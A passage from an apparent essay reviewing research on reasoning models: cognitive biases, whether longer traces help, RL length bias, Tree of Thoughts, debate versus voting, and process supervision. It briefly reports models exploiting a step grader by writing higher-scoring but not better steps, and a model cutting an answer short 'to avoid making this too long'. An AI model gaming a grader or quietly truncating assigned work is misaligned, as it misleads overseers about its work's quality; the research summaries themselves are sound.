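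The biases in Kahneman's own research gave a less encouraging result. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models, among them Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, on 30 management scenarios covering six biases. Each scenario had a neutral version and a version with something that tends to sway people. For anchoring, this was an irrelevant number that pulls people's estimates towards it. The bias score was

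s = k × (T − C)/(n − 1)

where C is the average answer to the neutral version, T the average answer to the other version, and n the number of points on the answer scale. The factor k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the answer moved as a person's would. If the average rises from 5 to 6.6 on an 11-point scale, in the direction expected of people, the score is 0.16.

Reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models that answered directly. Ignoring direction, their bias scores averaged 0.031 higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More thinking didn't reliably reduce the scores either. Anchoring, which averaged 0.163, was the only bias that clearly ran in the same direction as in people. On framing, where people choose differently depending on whether the options are worded as gains or losses, the models scored −0.336, the opposite of the human pattern.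 Loss aversion, confirmation bias and sticking with a failing project also leaned the opposite way in all seven models, though five scenarios per bias were too few to be sure.

For most of these biases, the fast mode made no human-like error for the slow mode to correct. Anchoring is the best test of the popular account, but that test used only five scenarios.

The scoring also has a weakness, because it treats any difference in answers between the two versions as a response to something irrelevant. Kraishan suggests that an agent maximising its expected gains would produce the loss aversion result. If so, the two versions differ in a way that matters, and the shift might be reasonable.

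The models also used fewer reasoning tokens than the settings allowed. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 used 620 on average and GPT-5.1 only 118. DeepSeek-R1 used around 1,600 whatever the setting, exceeding the lower limits. The experiment therefore can't show what effect much longer traces would have. Kraishan cites an earlier comparison by Knipper and colleagues in which two reasoning models were less affected by framing than other models but showed no similar advantage on other biases.

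Some psychologists would not expect deliberation to remove bias. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* discusses the work of Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that confirmation bias is part of reasoning itself, which people use largely to justify themselves and persuade others. In their view, people who reason alone entrench an opinion more often than they correct one. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* makes the related suggestion that an AI agent's reasoning may change how an outside influence reaches its decision without blocking that influence.

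Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average, less than a tenth of the anchoring effect, and the result was just short of statistical significance. System 2 Attention would instead delete the misleading number if the model recognised it as irrelevant, leaving the scenario close to its neutral version.

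## Longer thinking as better thinking

Many people would expect much longer traces to have reduced the biases that Kraishan measured, because we tend to believe that longer thinking means more effort and that more effort leads to better answers. AI companies now sell models on this basis. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, OpenAI's reasoning models have an effort setting from "none" to "max", and users pay for the reasoning tokens as part of the output.

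For a language model, thinking longer means writing more tokens. Researchers can therefore check whether longer traces lead to more correct answers, and whether a trace's length measures how much work a problem takes.

### Where longer traces help

*Exstill* notes that Google's Gemini 2.5 scores higher on competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science as its thinking budget increases. The theory of computation predicts such gains on problems that need more successive steps than a model's layers can perform.

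Reasoning models can now do research-level calculations. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. One requires finding a paper on a similar problem in five dimensions, adapting its equations to four and solving them numerically, which took one of that paper's authors about a day. The researchers gave the problems, without hints, to AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as web search and run their own code.

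GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under $3. Several of its other answers had seemed wrong until the experts found mistakes in their own solutions. Chandra and colleagues also point out that AI agents have solved major open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem.

Every agent in the physics test used its highest effort setting, but the amount of text they wrote varied widely.

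| Agent's model | Problems solved | Output tokens for all 50 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 0.9 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 7.2 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 5.8 million |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 23.0 million |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 9.7 million |

The best agent wrote the least, about 18,000 tokens per problem, while DeepSeek's wrote about 460,000. On one problem, Claude Opus 5.5 kept reaching the limit on output length and gave no answer, though it solved the same problem in a separate run without web search. These results show that trace length is a poor way to compare different models. A stronger model may need fewer steps and make fewer wrong turns. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a finding by Wu and colleagues that the best length for a chain of thought shrinks as models become more capable. The agents' results don't show that any of the models would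 have done better with less reasoning, because each agent ran only once per condition, with no change in effort.

### Which problems benefit

Before reasoning models were common, *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compiled 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Each compared prompting for a chain of thought with prompting for an immediate answer. Writing out steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbol manipulation, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without.

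Sprague and colleagues' own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the total gain from chain of thought came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's response. To find out why, they separated planning, such as turning a word problem into equations, from execution, such as solving them. Chain of thought helped mainly with execution, and an equation-solving program did that part even better.

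The study covered models prompted to write out steps, so its results might not hold for models trained to reason, though later work suggests that they partly do. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer reasoning did not reliably help with questions that depend on knowing facts. A model that has not learned a fact usually can't work it out by writing more.

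Results on everyday reasoning are mixed. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped models work out what a speaker meant in a social situation, but hurt on some questions about simple physics and others with tricky wording. The paper suggests that models sometimes had the right answer at first and abandoned it as they kept reasoning. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) examined questions about what other people know or believe. Longer reasoning traces were associated with more failures, and limiting the number of reasoning tokens helped.

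*SyntaxBench* (2026) tested simple operations on the letters in a string. With one solved example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking turned off, while Gemma4-31B scored almost the same either way on four tasks that it had nearly mastered. The paper also presents DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores of over 99% on two tasks as a case where thinking helps, but that model always writes a reasoning trace, so there is no score without thinking for comparison.

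### Tasks on which thinking harms people

Psychologists have found tasks on which people do worse if they think in words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used six of them to predict where a chain of thought would harm models. They expected harm only if whatever limits people on the task also limits models. In their judgement, this was true of three tasks:

- **Hidden grammars.** The model sees 15 strings of letters that follow hidden rules and judges whether a new string follows them too. People can often do this without being able to say how, and trying to put the rules into words can make them worse at it.
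- **Faces.** The model sees a face and picks out the same person from five pictures. People who first describe the face do worse, because words are poor at capturing the fine differences between faces.
- **Rules with exceptions.** The model learns labels for ten vehicles by going through the list repeatedly, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicts the label 80% of the time, but each vehicle also has a unique colour. People who try to explain the labels tend to look for a general rule and trip over the exceptions.

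Most of the models did worse on all three tasks when they used a chain of thought. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% on the grammars and from 64.0% to 51.2% on the faces, and it needed 12.5 passes through the vehicles to learn every label, compared with 2.9 when it answered directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the grammars, however, hardly changed. The paper's most quoted figure, a drop of 36.3 points on the grammars, compares two different models, OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o answering directly.

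The researchers did not expect harm on the other three tasks. On one of them, people who explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. Most models scored close to chance on this task when they answered directly, so they had little accuracy to lose. A chain of thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of statements, although Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 73.2% to 68.2%. On another task, a puzzle about tilting cups of water, people do better if they imagine the movement. Models have never experienced such movement, and a chain of thought made no significant difference to their accuracy.

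The last task was to choose the best of four apartments using a long list of their features. People choose badly after deliberating, probably because they cannot remember all the features, but a model has the whole list in its prompt. When one apartment was clearly the best, a chain of thought raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 81% to 95%. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse, mainly because it often failed to give an answer. The later conference version of the paper describes the effects on these three tasks as mixed.

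Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 comparisons from Sprague and colleagues, and found that starting from human failures had turned up significantly more cases of harm, and larger ones. But they also needed to know why thinking harmed people on each task, because anyone who assumed that models think as people do would have predicted harm on all six tasks and been wrong about the apartments.

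Liu and colleagues don't claim that models and people work the same way. They also admit that they had to adapt the human experiments, and that the changes may have removed the harm from the last three. They attribute the result for faces to language, which describes faces poorly whether a person or a model uses it.

### Longer traces on the same question

Researchers have also compared longer and shorter traces from the same model. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises with length, reaches a peak and then falls. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found this pattern on several problems from the AIME mathematics competition. On multiplication, DeepSeek-R1 always got the answer right for numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed above twelve digits, regardless of trace length.

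*The Deterministic Horizon* cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which incorrect responses used 225% more tokens than correct ones and switched between approaches far more often. Thinking for too long may cause mistakes, but a long trace can also be a sign that the model is struggling. Similarly, a person who spends three hours on an exam question is more likely to have got it wrong, but stopping them after one hour would not have helped.

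Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, used two methods that help separate these explanations. In one, they asked models for different amounts of reasoning. In the other, they asked each question five times without mentioning length and compared the shorter responses with the longer ones.

One of their tasks begins with a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange", followed by up to five irrelevant pieces of computer code or statements about probabilities. The model then has to say how many fruits there are, and the answer is always 2.

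When questions included irrelevant mathematics, Claude Opus 4 was right nearly 100% of the time with little or no reasoning and 85–90% of the time with long traces. Its accuracy fell when the researchers asked for more reasoning, as well as when trace length varied naturally, so the extra length was probably part of the cause. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy with five distractors fell from 70% on its shortest traces to 30% on its longest, but asking for longer traces had no such effect, so for this model length looks more like a symptom than a cause. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable, and when the distractors were code, it rose when the researchers asked for more reasoning.

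The traces suggest that models went wrong by trying to use everything in the prompt. They often considered the simple answer and then returned to the distractors. Using everything makes sense for exam questions, where most of the information matters. When models predicted grades from data about students, longer reasoning also led some of them to shift from reasonable guesses to plausible but misleading clues. Giving the models a few solved examples largely fixed this.

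Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to make longer reasoning fail, so their results don't measure how often it fails in ordinary use. On standard arithmetic tests such as GSM8K, accuracy stayed high as traces got longer.

A model can also use its tokens on several short attempts instead of one long trace. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) had a model skip its trace and make several quick attempts at formal proofs. At least one attempt was correct on 36.4% of the problems in one collection, compared with 34.8% for a single attempt with full thinking, and the quick attempts used about a quarter of the tokens. This works well for formal proofs because a program can pick out the correct attempt, but no such program exists for most everyday questions.

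### "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a well-known paper published by a team at Apple in June 2025, challenged the idea that longer thinking lets models solve harder problems. The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, on four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks, so 7 moves for 3 disks and 1,023 for 10.

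On small puzzles, the models that answered directly matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles the reasoning models did better, and on large ones every model scored zero. The reasoning models' traces grew longer as the puzzles got larger, but became shorter close to the point of failure, even though the models had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a fundamental limit on how far such models can reason.

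Critics replied within days, blaming the experiment's design. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), largely written by the AI model Claude Opus, pointed out that some of the puzzles were impossible. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a boat that holds three, which can't be done with six or more pairs. The Apple team had counted these cases as failures.

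Lawsen also argued that the answers were too long to write out. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 13 disks takes roughly 82,000 tokens, more than the limit of 64,000. However, Lawsen conceded that most models failed before they reached nine disks, which takes only about 5,000 tokens, and argued that the models cut their answers short on purpose. In another user's replication, one model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, nearly all of the programs were correct, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

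The objection about the river-crossing puzzle is decisive for the puzzle's larger versions. The test with programs is less convincing, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise that the models had probably seen many times. Knowing a procedure is also different from carrying it out for hundreds of moves without a mistake. But it is fair to ask why a model should have to do so without running a program. In the physics test, agents wrote programs to do their long calculations, and GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score is hard to reconcile with the fundamental limit that the Apple team proposed.

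The exchange also shows how difficult it is to define a "harder" puzzle. The Apple team measured difficulty by counting moves, but as Lawsen notes, every move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule. The shortest way to rearrange stacks of blocks has far fewer moves but takes much more searching to find.

### Why training makes traces longer

If longer traces mean more effort, a model whose traces grow during training seems to be learning to think harder. This is how *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a version of R1 that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone. It reports a steady increase in "thinking time" throughout training, "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation".

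Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that much of the increase comes from how the training method shares out its reward. The method gives each attempt a reward r of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then compares it with a group of attempts at the same problem:

A = (r − μ)/σ

where μ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Finally, it divides A equally among the tokens of the attempt, so that each token in an attempt of length L gets A/L.

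Suppose half the attempts in a group are correct. Then A is 1 for a correct attempt and −1 for a wrong one.

| Length of the attempt | Each token if correct | Each token if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| 1,000 tokens | +0.001 | −0.001 |

When training divides an answer's reward or penalty by its length, a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Training therefore favours shorter answers when the model is right and longer ones when it is wrong, so wrong answers can get longer even if the extra tokens don't help.

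The researchers checked this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. During training, correct responses got slightly longer and wrong ones got much longer. When they trained the model only on its correct attempts, neither changed much in length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) independently identified the same bias and also found it in many open-source versions of another training method.

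R1's longer traces may still have been useful. The model trained with DeepSeek's method, which lengthened responses, solved 71.4% of the Countdown problems, while the one trained only on correct attempts solved 53.6%. But the DeepSeek-trained model also learned from its incorrect attempts, which may explain its higher score. In a more direct test of length, *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) rewarded a small model for writing more. Its responses grew substantially, but its accuracy hardly changed.

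In a position paper against describing traces as thoughts, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers first celebrated longer traces as a sign that models were learning to reason, then shorter ones as a sign that models were learning to reason efficiently. In their view, neither change in length shows that a model has become better at reasoning.

### A long trace for an empty maze

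Researchers can test whether the length of a model's reasoning reflects a problem's difficulty only if they can measure that difficulty. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) used mazes and measured each maze's difficulty by the number of operations the A* search algorithm needs to solve it. Their model was a small transformer, like those in the swapped-trace experiments, trained on mazes with correct A* traces.

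The model could solve most new mazes like those in its training. The team then gave it 100 grids with no walls, where the path is obvious to a person and A* needs little search. The model found a valid path in only 5. On some of the easiest grids, it kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit without giving a valid answer.

On mazes like those in training, the model tended to write longer traces for harder mazes, as expected, because it had learned to imitate traces with that pattern. On mazes generated by a different method, the relationship weakened or disappeared. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how closely a problem resembles the training data, not on how much computation it needs.

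As with the swapped traces, that conclusion may not extend to large models. The model in this experiment was trained on only one kind of maze, so an empty grid was new to it. But the experiment does show that even if trace length seems to measure effort on familiar problems, it may not do so on unfamiliar ones.

### Human time and model tokens

De Varda and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about large models in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. They compared the length of models' traces with people's reaction times across a range of reasoning tasks, and found that models tended to write more on the problems that took people longer.

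Hu (2026) and Vankov and colleagues (2026) both objected, and *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) cites replies by de Varda and colleagues. De Varda and colleagues replied to Hu that traces "need not be faithful to account for the cost of human thinking", meaning that the number of tokens can predict how long people take even if the traces don't accurately describe what the model did. They replied to Vankov and colleagues that traces are linked to accuracy and capture important aspects of a problem's complexity.

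I think the reply to Hu is right, but it also limits what the finding can show. Multiplying 17 by 45 takes more steps than adding 3 and 4, so people should take longer to do it and models should produce longer traces. Models have also learned from text in which people write longer solutions to harder problems. Either could produce the correlation without any deeper similarity between the two kinds of thinking.

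In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) tried to rule out some of these simpler explanations. Abductive reasoning means finding the best explanation for something, as a doctor does with a set of symptoms. Arthur chose it because the form of these problems doesn't show how hard they are, so a model can't just write more when a problem looks complicated. Trace length still matched human effort, and models and people tended to make similar mistakes.

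*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* varied the reasoning budget of two open-weight OpenAI models and found that this did not change how closely their traces matched human effort. This may be because, as the title suggests, the setting limits how much a model can write without determining how much it writes on each problem. The paper also warns that token count is a crude measure of computation, since some tokens may take more work than others.

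These results may be compatible with the results from the empty mazes if the problems in the human comparisons resembled ones that the models had trained on. To test this, researchers would need problems that are easy for people but look unfamiliar or complicated to a model. The question about the apple and the orange comes close. Adding distractors left the question just as simple, but the models' traces got longer and their accuracy fell.

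## Deliberation as search and as debate

A longer trace is usually a single attempt at the problem. People who deliberate also compare alternatives, drop the bad ones and talk things over with others. In 2023, researchers turned these habits into two methods for language models. One method is to have a model search among possible steps, and the other is to have several copies of a model discuss a question.

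### A tree of possible steps

In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) compared a model's token-by-token choices to System 1 and wanted to add a slower planning process like System 2. They based its design on Newell, Shaw and Simon's description of problem solving as a search through a tree, where each point is a partial solution and each branch is a possible next step. A chain of thought follows one branch without comparing it with the others.

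Their main test was the Game of 24, which Wurgaft and colleagues later had people play while thinking aloud. Suppose the four numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13. The method has four parts:

1. **Decompose.** The researchers decide what counts as a step. Here it is one equation that replaces two of the numbers with their result, so every game takes three steps.
2. **Propose.** The model lists possible equations. One is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Another is 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13.
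3. **Evaluate.** The model rates whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It does this three times for each option.
4. **Search.** A program keeps the five options with the best ratings and asks the model to propose the next equation for each.

From 4, 4 and 10, the model can continue with 10 − 4 = 6 and then 4 × 6 = 24. No equations lead from 10, 13 and 13 to 24, so a chain of thought that starts with 4 + 9 = 13 fails at its first equation. About 60% of the chains failed this way.

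Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard games. They also tried self-consistency, which means sampling several answers and taking the most common one.

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 7.3% |
| One chain of thought | 4% |
| Self-consistency with 100 chains | 9% |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree, keeping one option per step | 45% |
| Tree, keeping five options per step | 74% |

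"Best of 100" counts a game as solved if any of the 100 chains was right. Self-consistency did much worse because the right answer often appeared among the chains but was rarely the most common one.

The most quoted comparison, 74% against 4%, is unfair because the tree used about 5,500 tokens per game, roughly 80 times as many as a single chain of thought. A better comparison is with the best of 100 chains, which used 6,700 tokens. The tree solved 25 percentage points more games with fewer tokens, although it cost more, at $0.74 per game compared with $0.47. So the way the tree used its computation mattered, as well as the amount.

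However, the researchers had helped the method a good deal by designing its steps around the fact that every solution consists of three equations. The game also has at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 ways to choose those equations, and an ordinary program could try them all almost instantly. On 100 grade-school word problems, where nobody had worked out suitable steps in advance, a simple version of the tree scored 90% and a chain of thought scored 86%.

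The results don't show that the tree works because it resembles human deliberation. Newell and Simon had compared their program's steps with people's, but Yao and colleagues compared only success rates. They did test which part of the method mattered most, by giving one job at a time to a weaker model, GPT-3.5. The success rate fell from 74% to 64% when GPT-3.5 did the rating, and to 31% when it proposed the equations. At least in this game, proposing good equations mattered more than rating them well.

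### Copies of a model in debate

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) took the idea for *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* from group discussion. Three copies of one model answer a question separately. Each copy then receives the other two answers, with their reasoning, and writes a new answer. On the earlier problem about the cafeteria's apples, for example, two copies might answer 9 and the third 27. The third would then receive two worked solutions that reach 9, and might change its answer.

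On 100 grade-school problems, debate scored 85%, a majority vote among three copies 81%, and a single copy 77%. But debate's four-problem lead over voting could easily be due to chance. Du and colleagues also noticed that the copies were "agreeable" and sometimes settled confidently on a wrong answer.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) identifies another flaw in the comparison. Three copies that answer once and then debate for two rounds produce nine responses, while the vote had used only three. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same prompts on all 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set, and gave both methods the same number of responses.

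| Responses | Debate | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

A single response scored 76.7%, so debate did help. But six more responses added only half a point when the copies used them to debate, compared with almost six points when the responses were counted as extra votes. Huang and colleagues concluded that debate is less a form of critique than another way of making a model's answers consistent.

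Voting works well because the right answer only needs to be the most common. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives each of two wrong answers 30% of the time. A single response will probably be wrong, but with enough responses the right answer will almost certainly win the vote. If a wrong answer is the most common, adding more responses makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

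### Whether debate beats voting

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared voting with three forms of debate on seven sets of questions, using five copies of a small model. With Qwen2.5-7B, voting averaged 76.9% and the best form of debate 73.8%. With Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. Voting used only the copies' first answers, so it scored higher with fewer responses. The largest gap was in simple arithmetic, where Qwen scored 99% by voting. In the form of debate where every copy saw all the others' answers, Qwen scored 76% after two rounds and 67% after three.

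Choi and colleagues also offered a mathematical explanation. In their model, each copy has some points for every possible answer, and it gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the points. After each round, it adds one point for every response it has seen, including its own. Suppose five copies each start with 6 points for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one. On average, three of the five will answer correctly, so each copy's expected share for the right answer becomes

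(6 + 3)/(10 + 5) = 0.6

which is where it started. A particular debate may move the copies towards the right answer or away from it, but on average the debate changes nothing.

The proof assumes that the copies only count answers and ignore the arguments, which is debatable. If a sound argument changed more answers than a bad one, debate would help. But when Choi and colleagues measured the copies' average accuracy after each round, it barely changed, as their model predicts.

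They then tried to make debate favour correct answers. Preventing a copy from changing a right answer once it had found one raised Qwen's average to about 83%, but this requires knowing the right answer in advance. A practical version, in which a copy keeps its answer if that answer matches the majority's, reached about 76%, still slightly below voting.

Later results vary, but none of them gives debate a large and consistent lead:

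- *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that additional rounds of debate before a vote lowered accuracy.
- In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's did at least as well as debating copies on a set of hard exam questions.
- *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found debate slightly ahead of voting on average, because most of the questions it won were offset by others it lost.
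- *Hear Both Sides* (2026) is more favourable. Its version of debate passes on only a selection of the copies' messages, chosen for diversity, and beat a majority vote in 8 of 12 comparisons.

The comparison with human groups may fail because members of a group usually know different things, while copies of one model have the same parameters. Choi and colleagues tried to vary the copies by telling them to act as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer. Such a prompt can make a copy write like a doctor, but it can't add medical knowledge that the model lacks. On medical questions, debate among these copies scored up to 84.2%, compared with 82.4% for voting. On GSM8K, copies with similar roles did better by voting, at 93.7% compared with 89% for the best debate.

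### Grading the steps

Tree of Thoughts and debate both organise a model's work without changing the model. Researchers have since moved some of this organisation into training. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), for instance, copies of a model debate a question, and the model then learns from the traces that agree with the majority.

Another approach resembles a teacher who gives marks for working as well as for the answer. Whereas outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, process supervision grades each step, so an attempt with T steps earns

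R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where each r is the grade for one step. If two mistakes happen to cancel out, an outcome reward gives the attempt full marks, but a process reward can penalise both mistakes. This is the problem that Zelikman and colleagues ran into when STaR kept traces that had reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared the two kinds of feedback for training a grader, a model that scores solutions. A large model replaced human markers in supervising smaller graders. Some graders learned from a mark for every step, some from a mark for the whole solution, and others only from whether the final answer was correct. Each grader then picked the best of 500 solutions to a mathematics problem. The graders trained on marked steps made the best choices, regardless of the amount of training data.

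*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimated that step-by-step feedback improved a grader's results as much as training the underlying model with about eight times the computation. Grading each step therefore looked like a natural way to train reasoning models. But a grader needs to be more reliable for training a model than for choosing among finished solutions, because the model can adapt to the grader's weaknesses during training.

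DeepSeek's team tried step-by-step grading while developing R1 and gave three reasons it did not work well for them. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step, and it is also hard to tell whether a step is correct. The model being trained also learns to exploit the grader by writing steps that score higher without being better, and retraining the grader to prevent this takes more computation and complicates the process. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes process rewards, which grade individual steps, as giving more detailed feedback but being harder to collect and easier to exploit.

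The developers also tried the kind of tree search that had worked for Go and chess. But a language model has far more tokens to choose from than a chess player has moves, so the number of possible continuations grows much faster. The developers limited how far the search could expand from each point, and it sometimes got stuck on a mediocre solution. The search also relied on a second network to judge partial solutions, and this network was hard to train well enough for the model to keep improving.

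*DeepSeek-R1* says these failures do not mean the methods can't work. It reports that a grader is good at ranking finished answers, and that tree search can help an already trained model. For training R1-Zero, the developers rewarded only correct answers and a simple format, which are harder to exploit than a grader's scores. They also skipped the usual step of first fine-tuning on example solutions, because they suspected that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration". Sutton had made much the same argument in "The Bitter Lesson".

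Training of this kind led R1-Zero to do some of what Tree of Thoughts had arranged from outside the model. Within a single trace, it tries an approach, checks the result and goes back to try another. On the 2024 AIME competition, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems with one trace each. GPT-4o, which was not trained to reason in this way, scored 13.4% with a vote among 64 answers. The two models differ in other ways too, but independent attempts are at a disadvantage because none can build on what another has found.

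### "Societies of thought"

Researchers soon also used debate to explain what happens inside a single trace. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) claim that reasoning models do well because they simulate a conversation among several perspectives, not only because they compute for longer. The paper cites Mercier and Sperber's view that human reasoning evolved for arguing with others.

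They collected traces for 8,262 problems and had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, count four behaviours: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, expressing conflict between perspectives, and reconciling them. Even for traces of similar length, the share containing questions and answers was 34.5 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3.

Gemini also divided each trace among imagined speakers and rated their personalities. It found seven perspectives in R1's attempt to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". One objected that a new version added the word "deep-seated".

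To check these judgements, Kim and colleagues gave Gemini transcripts of real debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated 0.86 with the true numbers. But every debate had at least two participants, so the check can't show whether Gemini would recognise one person thinking something over. The definitions make this worse, because they count "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict between perspectives, even though someone correcting their own arithmetic could say the same thing.

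A simpler possible explanation for part of the difference between R1 and V3 is that DeepSeek wanted R1's traces to sound like conversations. Before the reinforcement learning that produced R1, the company trained the model on thousands of examples with a "conversational, human-aligned thinking process".

That can't explain Kim and colleagues' experiments with other models. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. Questions and conflicts became more common as accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Before this training, they also taught some models to write dialogues and others to write monologues. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the Qwen model taught with dialogues scored 38% and the one taught with monologues scored 28%. In a similar experiment with a Llama model, the scores after 150 steps were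 40% and about 18%.

The dialogue format helped these small models, but the benefit may not have come from having several speakers. Dialogues naturally contain doubts and changes of direction, while the printed example of a monologue goes straight through a derivation. A better control would be a monologue with as many of both. The Qwen model trained on neither format also caught up eventually.

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues found a pattern in a model's activations that usually appeared with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in conversation. Strengthening this pattern raised the model's accuracy on Countdown from 27.1% to 54.8%. It also made the model check its results more often, which helps in a game of trial and error even without a simulated conversation. In a statistical analysis, the researchers attributed less than half of the gain to checking and similar strategies,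 but this doesn't show that the rest came from a simulated group.

Kambhampati and colleagues object to this way of reading traces in general, though they don't name Kim and colleagues. They argue that a person who says "aha" may be reporting a sudden change in their mind, but a model that writes "aha" only adds one more token to the text. This goes a little too far, because later passes can also use the internal numbers that the network computed at that position. But they are right that the word alone doesn't show that the model has had an insight, and the same applies to phrases that sound like disagreement.

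McDermott's renaming test would change "society of thought" to "a trace with many questions and corrections". All the measurements stay the same, and the claim that such traces help small models learn is still interesting, but the new name no longer suggests a group. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one simulated mind imagining one. Neither option covers a trace that only resembles a discussion.

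### Where explicit search still wins

Outside methods can still help reasoning models. Taking a majority vote across several attempts raised R1's score on the 2024 AIME problems from 79.8% to 86.7%, because a long trace can get stuck on a wrong idea that another attempt avoids.

External search works best when something other than the model can check the results. Davidson and colleagues describe Parsel, a method that divides a programming task into small functions and has a model write several versions of each. A program then searches for a combination that passes the tests. Parsel solved 75% more tasks than the comparison models did when they wrote complete programs directly. Kambhampati and colleagues call the general pattern "generate and test", in which a model proposes solutions and an outside checker accepts or rejects them. If the checker also reports what is wrong, the model can use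 that in its next attempt.

Tree of Thoughts had no such checker during its search and relied on GPT-4's own ratings. In a test on 20 small crosswords, it got 60% of the words right, compared with under 16% for a chain of thought, and solved four puzzles completely. But GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct words, such as "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum" that it treated as a typing error. When the researchers stopped the search from discarding options that GPT-4 rated impossible, it got fewer words right overall but found the solutions to three puzzles it had missed.

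## Reflection and self-correction

Two other methods from 2023 depend even more than Tree of Thoughts on a model's judgement of its own work. In both, the model finishes an answer, criticises it and writes another. People do the same when they reread a draft, or think about why something failed before trying again.

### Drafting and revising

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, describe a method "motivated by how humans refine their written text". They give the example of someone who drafts an email saying "Send me the data ASAP", notices that it sounds rude and rewrites it. For the claim that people solve problems in this way, they cite a 1962 paper by Herbert Simon, among others. The method is a loop:

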